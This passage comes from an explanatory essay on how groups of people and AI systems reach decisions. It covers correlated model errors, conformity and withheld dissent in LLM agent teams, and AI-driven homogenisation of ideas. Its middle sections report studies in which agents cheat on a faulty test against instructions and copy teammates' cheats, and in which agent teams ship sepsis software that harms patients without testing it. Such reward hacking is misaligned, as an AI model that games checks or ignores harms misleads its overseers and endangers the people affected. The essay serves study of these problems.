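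In real groups of models, as in group 2, the right answer can be present but outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Choosing the right model for each question is also difficult. Chen tested four automatic methods on a different set of questions, and none did appreciably better than using the best model every time.

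Joint failures depend heavily on the form of the question. Chen gave a smaller set of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, the models almost never all failed the same question. When they had to write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of the 79. A group of models can look more diverse on a multiple-choice test because a lucky guess by one member prevents a joint failure. The panel's questions have no options to choose from, so leaderboard results may make its AI agents look safer in combination than they are.

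Combining different models can still improve accuracy if they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the single best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers, and their votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. But across all possible trios from a pool of 15 models, including badly matched ones, the majority vote was less accurate on average than the trio's best model.

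Chen's ceiling applies only when the group's final answer is one that some member would have given alone. Discussion can produce an answthat nobody started with, as when members solve a hidden profile by combining their facts. This is an advantage of linking members over just counting their votes, but the members must have the necessary information between them. If every model learned the same false claim about a drug and nobody else in the group knows better, more discussion won't expose it.

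### When many organisations use similar models

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. This can harm people even if the decision-makers never meet. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, however many firms they applied to. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get none. When each of the 20 firms picked one of the available language models at random, about 20% got none.

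Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would also agree about many of them. The harm falls on suitable applicants who can't get a second opinion because every model repeats the first one's mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about the same number of people get jobs and those whom the firms favour have more offers to choose from.

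### Whether the errors reach people

Correlated models reduce the accuracy of a human group only if people take on the models' errors. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards, and estimated how far the forecast had moved towards the language models' forecasts, beyond any movement towards the truth.

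The estimate was 2.3% of the distance, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. This is compatible with no influence, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The result does make a shift as large as 30% unlikely for these forecasters, but they were hard to mislead because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. The test also covers only the first months of ChatGPT, and Spiro used forecasts from later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time. It therefore can't show what happens now that AI advice is part of everyday work.

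Spiro found signs that the influence had run from people to the models. Human forecasters before ChatGPT most overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated it by about 25 points. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the models learned common human errors from human writing. If so, consulting them will often fail to correct a bias that a group already has.

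People can adopt an AI's mistakes. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers from three French and Italian universities in which people had access to wrong AI answers. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share of people who said they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. That last change could be especially damaging when a group votes, because people who would have harmlessly abstained may instead confidently repeat the same wrong answer, and enough of them can decide the vote.

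But advice in ordinary use is often right. *AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which 991 people, most of them helped by an advanced AI assistant, answered six forecasting questions. Assistance improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over a control group, and the results did not consistently show that the assistants made the crowd's forecasts less varied or its combined judgment worse.

The most detailed test of a shared adviser comes from a teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025, revised 2026), He, Li and colleagues trained 336 medical novices to judge whether spots on lung scans were cancerous. Some had help from an AI system while they studied ten example cases, some while they diagnosed 30 new ones, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 new cases. The researchers then calculated the majority vote of every possible committee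 of three within each condition, although the members had never conferred.

| When the novices had the AI | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of committees | Accuracy of committees if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

When novices used the same AI during diagnosis, their committees performed closer to how they would have if members' errors had been independent. Unlike in the example of the hundred people, the novices' errors were not independent to begin with. Without AI, a novice who got a scan wrong shared the mistake with an average of 47 of the 83 others, compared with about 27 if mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans. With AI during diagnosis, the average was 26, compared with an expected 20. The AI apparently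 corrected mistakes that many novices had in common.

The novices also used their own judgment. Those who had the AI only during diagnosis disagreed with 67% of its wrong classifications and 23% of its right ones. They could see the scan, and the best performers won money. People who ask a chatbot about something they can't inspect have less chance to catch its mistakes. The committees were also small enough that shared advice would help even under the earlier example's assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a group of a hundred.

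AI help during training made individuals more accurate, but their committees fell 6.4 points short of the independent benchmark, compared with 5.1 points for committees of novices who never had the AI. He and colleagues suggest that the trainees' reasoning became more uniform because they had all learned from the same ten annotated cases. Their committees still did better than those without any AI, but gained less from having three members than the individual scores would suggest.

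### Adding members who err differently

The same arithmetic shows why mixed groups can do better than groups of similar models. Suppose a model has a typical error of 5. Averaging its estimate with that of an equally good model, with an error correlation of 0.77, reduces the error to 4.7. If the second estimate instead comes from a person whose typical error is 7 but unrelated to the model's, the error falls to 4.3, so the person helps more than the second model despite being less accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports the same principle from work on forecasting.

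Medical diagnosis provides the strongest demonstration. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Their software matched different names for the same disease and gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of each list and to models and physicians with better past accuracy.

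The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of either alone. Individually, the models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. When a model missed it, a single physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians had listed it 55% to 65% of the time. Two models were also more likely to make the same wrong first choice than a model and a physician were.

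The cases came from an educational platform whose editors may have left out both routine and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic. Adding a physician also helped the best model least. Today's models are far stronger than those tested, so a physician may now add less, unless people are good at catching the mistakes that remain.

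More importantly for tightly linked groups, the physicians and models never saw each other's answers. The benefit came from combining separate judgments, and contact could have reduced it. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts that were 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

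*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people AI advice with a procedure that keeps human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI system answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two disagree. The researchers used more than 41,000 existing decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to calculate how the procedure would have performed. It beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

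People advised by the AI were too reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and a person had first thought otherwise, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently reached that answer 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, while advised people kept their own correct answer in 80%. The cases that misled the AI often misled people too, so using a second person was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice on those cases. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it works poorly where people can do little better than guess.

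The chatbot panel could use a version of this for its factual questions by recording each person's estimate before anyone opens an AI assistant. If all four people have already asked the same assistant, their votes won't be independent, even though they haven't yet spoken to each other.

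## How disagreement is withheld or overruled

Once the members of a group start talking, the group can lose a right answer that one of them already had. Suppose five members of the chatbot panel favour a strict refusal policy, and the charity worker thinks it will cost lives. The charity worker may keep quiet and vote for the policy anyway. They may object and be ignored. Or they may give up their view because everyone else seems sure. The panel adopts the same policy in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A secret ballot helps a member who is afraid to speak, but not one whom the others ignore or one who has given up the view before the vote.

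### Standing alone against a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would give an obviously wrong answer to agree with a group. A volunteer sat with several actors posing as participants, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Volunteers went along with them about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). That rate fell to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer.

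Asch also varied the number of actors. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports error rates of 2.8% against one actor, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Adding more than three did not increase the pressure. Three copies of one language model could form a majority of three, although their agreement is hardly better evidence than one copy's answer.

Because the volunteers answered aloud, we can't tell from their errors whether they doubted their eyes or only hid what they saw. Social psychologists call it compliance when people agree in public but disagree in private. In a human-AI collective, this is withheld dissent, where a member disagrees with the visible majority but publicly gives the majority's answer.

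### Why it helps to disagree

Disagreement can help a group even when nobody in it is right, but it did not in a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus. They divided the facts in some groups so that members would split between two inferior candidates, and expected the disagreement to help. The split groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose facts all favoured the same inferior candidate.

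Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, thought the idea deserved a better test. Handing out different facts doesn't reliably make people disagree, so some of the "split" groups may not have been split. In a 2002 experiment, some of the same researchers had looked at members' actual preferences. Groups of three chose among three options, and found the best one 50% of the time when each member preferred a different option, 5% when they were split two to one, and never when they all agreed. But if all three members prefer different options, one of them must already prefer the best, so the 50% might show only that it helps to have someone who is right.

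To separate the two explanations, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice of four job candidates. One candidate was the best and the other three were equally attractive, so all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that started out disagreeing chose the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate, and more often still when a member had. Having one dissenter against two helped as much as having all three members disagree.

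Groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively, and this accounted for most of the benefit. Members who all prefer the same candidate can decide quickly by comparing preferences, but members who disagree have to give reasons, and in doing so they mention the missing facts.

### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of how a few members who are right can persuade a group that is wrong. Each member has a private answer and makes a public statement, and in every round it sees the latest statements of several others. If most of them agree with its private answer, it states that answer. If most of them disagree, it does one of two things:

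- With probability *c*, it withholds its answer and states the majority's. It then adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*.
- Otherwise, it states its own answer.

A member that states its own answer may also reconsider, with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. When it reconsiders, it reaches the right answer with probability *r*.

Now suppose that nearly everyone is wrong. The few who are right always face a wrong majority. In each round, a share *c* × *a* of them hide their answer and then lose it. The share who speak up, 1 − *c*, have two effects. Their statements make some of the wrong members reconsider, which wins converts, but the speakers see disagreement all around them and some of them reconsider too, occasionally for the worse. The net gain for each right member who speaks is γ = ρ(2*r* − 1), which Mansuri and colleagues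 call the net correction rate. The right minority grows only if (1 − *c*)γ is larger than *c* × *a*. Rearranged, this means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*)

If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, then *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55:

| Chance of withholding (*c*) | Gain from speaking up | Loss from withholding | The right minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 | Grows |
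| 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Stays about the same |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.35 | Dies out |

In this model, if members never adopt the views they voice (*a* = 0), *c*\* is 1, and a minority that is right can recover even if it speaks up only occasionally. If they always adopt those views (*a* = 1), *c*\* falls to 0.375. Above *c*\*, a group can still finish right if enough of its members start right. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, γ is zero and the minority can't grow even when everyone speaks freely.

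The number of others each member sees also matters. Two members who see only each other have no critical rate, because one member's right statement is all the other sees. With three or more visible colleagues, a lone right statement is always outnumbered. Further links do not change *c*\*, but they slightly lower the rate of withholding at which a group can first get stuck on mostly wrong answers.

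### What happened in teams of language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models. In their main task, teams of five agents chose between two job candidates over three rounds. The agents could see each other's recommendations, and each could share one private finding per round. The researchers told some teams to answer honestly even if it meant contradicting everyone else. They told others that the team valued agreement and would judge them on cohesion as well as correctness. The rest received neither instruction.

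Agents withheld least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion instruction. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own *c*\*, the less its discussion improved on the vote it took beforehand. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions that required several steps of research. Telling agents to be honest increased the gain from discussion and is one of the easiest remedies to apply.

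Models that reason at length before answering remained above *c*\* under every instruction. They withheld less than the others but adopted the majority's answer more often, which lowered *c*\*. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion.

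These results depend on how one measures an agent's "private belief". In every round, the researchers asked each agent the same question in two separate requests with the same information. One request was for an answer the team would see, and the other said that nobody would see the reply. The researchers treat the private reply as a measurement and don't claim that it is what the model really believes. When an agent gave both answers in a single reply, some rounds that would have counted as adopting the majority's answer counted as withholding disagreement instead.

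The withholding rate also includes some honest changes of mind, because it counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the round before, even if new evidence has since persuaded it. For the reasoning models, the shared evidence and the agent's latest private answer both supported the majority in most of the counted rounds. Such an agent is stating its actual view, though the evidence that persuaded it may be one-sided.

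A further experiment, run with each of four models, supports this reading. The researchers replaced every agent's public statement with its private answer, so that no dissent could stay hidden. This increased the gain from discussion only for GPT-4o-mini's teams, because the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were already saying in public what they said in private. When the researchers instead forced every agent to state the visible majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared for all four models. Forced silence can therefore undermine discussion, but newer models seem to lose right answers mainly by changing their minds rather than hiding their views. A secret ballot after the discussion would do little for them, but recording their answers beforehand would preserve what they had thought.

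The model also underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong start. In real discussions, teams recovered when hidden facts reached the group, but the model includes no facts, only right and wrong answers. This is another reason for members to share evidence as well as conclusions.

### Consensus that nobody intended

Agents can follow a majority without seeing one. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents 480 cases from fields such as hiring and workplace safety. The agents had to approve each case, block it or send it for review. They first decided alone, then saw comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision without stating a vote.

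Accuracy fell in all nine models, by 13 to 48 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 78% to 61%. A small Qwen model dropped the most, from 77% to 29%. In 47% of its cases, at least three of the four agents were right alone, but at most one was right after the comments. The agents also misjudged what the others had privately decided, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong about this 77% of the time.

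Showing agents the others' real private decisions brought most models back to about their original accuracy, though one small Llama model got slightly worse. Sheshanarayana and colleagues think this corrected a false belief about the group. But the private decisions were mostly right, so an agent that copies the majority would have recovered too. The comments were also scripted, and agents in a live discussion might write fewer misleading hints or answer them. Still, the experiment gives groups some reason to collect private decisions first and show them to everyone, which is easy to do.

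Live groups of agents can also agree too readily. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Knop, Hendriks and Sturm, 2026) compared discussions among language models with discussions among people. When an agent asked its peers for their opinions, they quickly agreed and skipped the critical examination that people usually do. Knop and colleagues found no sign that social pressure caused this, which suggests reassuring agents that they may disagree would not be enough.

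In large groups, small tendencies to go along can add up to an outcome that no member preferred. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which agents meet in random pairs and each chooses one of two words. They score points if their words match and lose points if they don't, and they remember only their last five meetings. GPT-4o agents started with no clear preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98% and groups of a thousand every time. In one case, Llama agents individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

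Neither word is correct. "Misalignment" here means only that the group's choice departs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. Most of the results come from simulations that used choice probabilities taken from the models, and direct runs of the models closely matched the simulations. In a test with a group of three, chance can easily hide a bias that decides every outcome in a group of a thousand.

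### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can copy bad conduct as well as bad answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

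A teammate's cheat shows other agents how to pass the test, and the "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these influences by changing only the label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents copied the method even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. A group that leaves rejected work where everyone can read it may therefore spread the conduct it rejected.

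Honest agents could slow this down by warning the others in the team chat, especially if the system had not yet approved a cheat:

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

A second warning helped, much as a single ally helped Asch's volunteers. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An objection can therefore work well if it comes early and has support, but most agents ignore a lone objector once the system has rewarded cheating.

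Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share rose only to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents when links ran at random across the network and 26% when neighbours were mostly linked to each other. This difference would fit with bad conduct spreading faster through short paths, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

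None of the agents in these networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But in a separate experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. The choice of model matters too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

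### Problems that are nobody's job

A member may also stay silent because a problem seems to be someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in AI agents by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team running on the same model.

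In one task, teams of agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who couldn't message each other.

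The teams' software caught fewer cases of sepsis than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's ability nor its record on another task shows how safely a team of its copies will behave.

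Another AI system read the transcripts of the sepsis task. It found that the teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and the same behaviours accounted for much less of the gap in the news task. They are still a plausible explanation, because developers train agents to stick to the work they are given, and no agent in these teams was given responsibility for the safety of the finished software.

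More communication didn't reliably solve the problem. A group chat helped two models somewhat. Having agents review each other's work was unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, but on the news task it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

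The chatbot panel could make the same mistake if the toxicologist checks the doses, the lawyer checks the liability and nobody checks how the finished policy affects someone who has already taken a drug. It would be better to have one member test the whole policy, with the power to hold it back.

### Whether people yield to a majority of AI systems

Early experiments that replaced Asch's actors with robots gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one in which people did not significantly conform to the robots and another in which they did. Language models can give reasons as well as answers, which makes them more like human advisers.

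Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make 50 predictions each, about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. Participants answered alone, saw the advice of one or more AI systems with short explanations, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time. These are the results for people who disagreed with the majority of a panel of three:

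| Prediction | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of the three were wrong | Adopted a right answer from all three AIs | Adopted a right answer from two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer, as an ally did in Asch's experiments. But it also made them less likely to accept good advice. When people disagreed with the panel's majority, they ended up right 47% to 51% of the time if the panel was split and 53% to 57% if it was unanimous. The dissent made people more stubborn but no better at judging whom to believe. The researchers didn't control which cases split the panel, so those cases may also have been harder.

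People relied on a panel of five AI systems about as much as on a single one by nearly every measure, so influence did not rise steadily with the number of systems. Participants' final answers on the income and dating predictions were slightly more accurate with three systems than with one, and five did no better than three. Participants also reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Many may have followed a unanimous panel because they took its agreement as evidence.

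People may yield to a single AI on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants heard six actors on a video call give the same unusual answer. Others heard one synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI system, give either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of reasons. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the six actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

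One AI that gave reasons was therefore about as influential as six people. It may have persuaded people more than it pressured them, and they lost nothing if the argument was good, but the voice was a recording that gave answers most people reject, with reasons as brief as a mention of minimising harm. On the chatbot panel, an agent that can always quote a principle could sway the others on how much risk to accept, even if the principle supports the opposite conclusion equally well.

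### Asking an AI to argue the other side

If disagreement helps, a group could appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which this improved human groups' decisions, though they note that the added structure may explain some of the improvement. The advocate may also argue half-heartedly or hesitate to challenge someone powerful, though an AI advocate would not be risking a promotion.

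Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could support dissenters. They put 96 people in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, the model regularly questioned the majority's view, which made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. In another, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Hiding the source of the messages was meant to protect the juniors, but it also took away their authorship, and Lee and colleagues warn that a group may discount a person's objection when a model presents it as its own.

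The experiment measured how people felt, not how well they decided. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with a junior member. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing, but another thought the AI wasn't worth the extra effort if the outcome was going to be the same.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* helped many more groups agree on the right candidate. It played devil's advocate, but it also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members, so the improvement can't be credited to its objections. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), a larger experiment with 281 groups, found that a GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected their decisions. Among AI agents,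 the adversarial member in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tests helped one model's groups and hurt another's.

A devil's advocate may raise objections without knowing anything the others don't, whereas people who really disagree often do so because they have seen different facts. A fair test of AI devil's advocates would compare groups where an AI only argues the other side, groups where an AI only draws out quiet members, and groups where someone already disagrees.

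## Whether variety survives when people and AI build on each other's work

A group can only benefit from disagreement if its members have different ideas. AI may reduce that variety before anyone starts talking, because many people now get their ideas, wording and facts from the same few systems. A fall in the variety of ideas, wording or opinions across a population is called homogenisation.

### From one draft to the next model

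Suppose the chatbot panel asks an AI agent to draft a policy, then edits and publishes it. Panels at other companies find the policy through their own AI assistants and borrow from it. Developers then train new models on these policies, and the models learn that this is how most companies handle the question, although every policy goes back to one draft. In a USC Dornsife article, Morteza Dehghani, who studies AI's effect on language, describes the same loop, in which AI output becomes part of what people know and then part of what the next AI systems learn.

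When AI systems work only from each other's output, that output can quickly lose variety. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems repeatedly described an image and generated a new one from the description. The results converged on bland stock images, although nobody had retrained the systems. Training models on earlier models' output can do more damage, known as "model collapse". In an example from Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, a prompt about 14th-century architecture ended up producing a list of jackrabbits.

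AI-written text can influence later AI answers without any retraining, because search tools retrieve it. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), simulated AI search tools that relied on AI-written pages became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Graphite, a company that sells advice on appearing in AI search results, did the research.

Unlike in these closed loops, people in ordinary use keep adding new material, but they may add less of it in public. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* warns that people who ask ChatGPT questions may contribute less to open sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and AI developers get training text.

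### Why a better average can mean a worse best idea

Suppose 100 people each propose a policy, and a fair test would give their proposals an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best proposal will typically score about 75. Now suppose an AI assistant raises the average to 55 but leads people to the same ideas, so that only ten of the proposals are different. The best of ten will typically score about 70, which is worse than before even though the average has improved. The group would need about 28 different proposals to match its earlier best.

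This loss matters only if the group can recognise a good proposal. A group that picks at random should prefer the higher average. But variety can also help later, when members combine parts of different ideas, as people did with the routes between cities. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) cites supporting research on cultural evolution and on organisations.

### Better stories that are more alike

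In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without help. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

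Writers who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable the story was for its readers and for publication. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative hardly gained at all. But the stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the others in its group, which is about 11% of the 8.1-point range covered by the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

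How people get ideas from AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having ten AI personas generate 300 plots. Stories based on these plots were at least as varied as stories people wrote on their own. Switching between companies' chatbots may not have the same effect. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same creativity tests. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's, and settings that made the chatbots more random led to nonsense.

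*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. Works made with AI were more alike by about a third of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant effect that publication bias did not explain. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of AI-assisted works would be more like the rest than the average unaided work is.

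The effect was strongest when people were solving a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The chatbot panel's work is closer to the public transport task. A few of the studies also found that people's ideas remained more alike in later tasks without AI. If that holds up, asking members to write their first drafts alone may not fully restore variety among people who use the same assistant every day.

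### Style and substance

Similar wording does less harm to a group's judgment than similar ideas, and AI does not always affect both. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed over 880,000 texts. They measured how much the complexity of writing varied within each of three groups: Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variation fell in all three after ChatGPT's launch, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. Increases in AI-written text predicted falls in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

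Such trends can have other causes, so Sourati and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. The polished texts usually varied less in complexity than the originals. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, which halved their variance. When Llama 3 only corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance did not fall. The meaning hardly changed, with 87% of rewrites scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same as the original.

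So polishing left the substance mostly unchanged, but it removed clues about who had written a text, which can matter when a group wants to know whose experience it is hearing about. Software that guessed traits such as age and political affiliation was less accurate on the polished versions, and more often classified the writers as older, male and politically liberal. If a teenager sends the chatbot panel an AI-polished account of being refused help, the panel may not recognise it as a teenager's.

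Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared college admissions essays by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the essays used more varied words but their ideas were more alike. Three controlled experiments showed that AI use can cause this pattern.

The findings of the two studies can both be right. Sourati and colleagues measured how much complexity varies between texts, and a hundred essays can all use a rich vocabulary and still be equally complex. The AI's role probably also differed, since it received a finished text in the rewriting experiment, whereas applicants could ask it what to write about.

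Readers can easily miss the loss of ideas. Even when they considered many essays together, raters in the admissions study judged the later ones more creative because their words were more varied. A panel that reads a hundred AI-assisted public comments could likewise mistake fluent wording for a wide range of views. The panel could check by reducing each comment to its main claim and reasons, then counting how many are distinct.

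### How much of what is known gets through

People also use chatbots to look up facts, and the chatbots may keep giving them the same ones. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

Their score for variety is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the claims they found. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and three others make up 10% each, the score is about 2.6. The formula is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of claim *i*.

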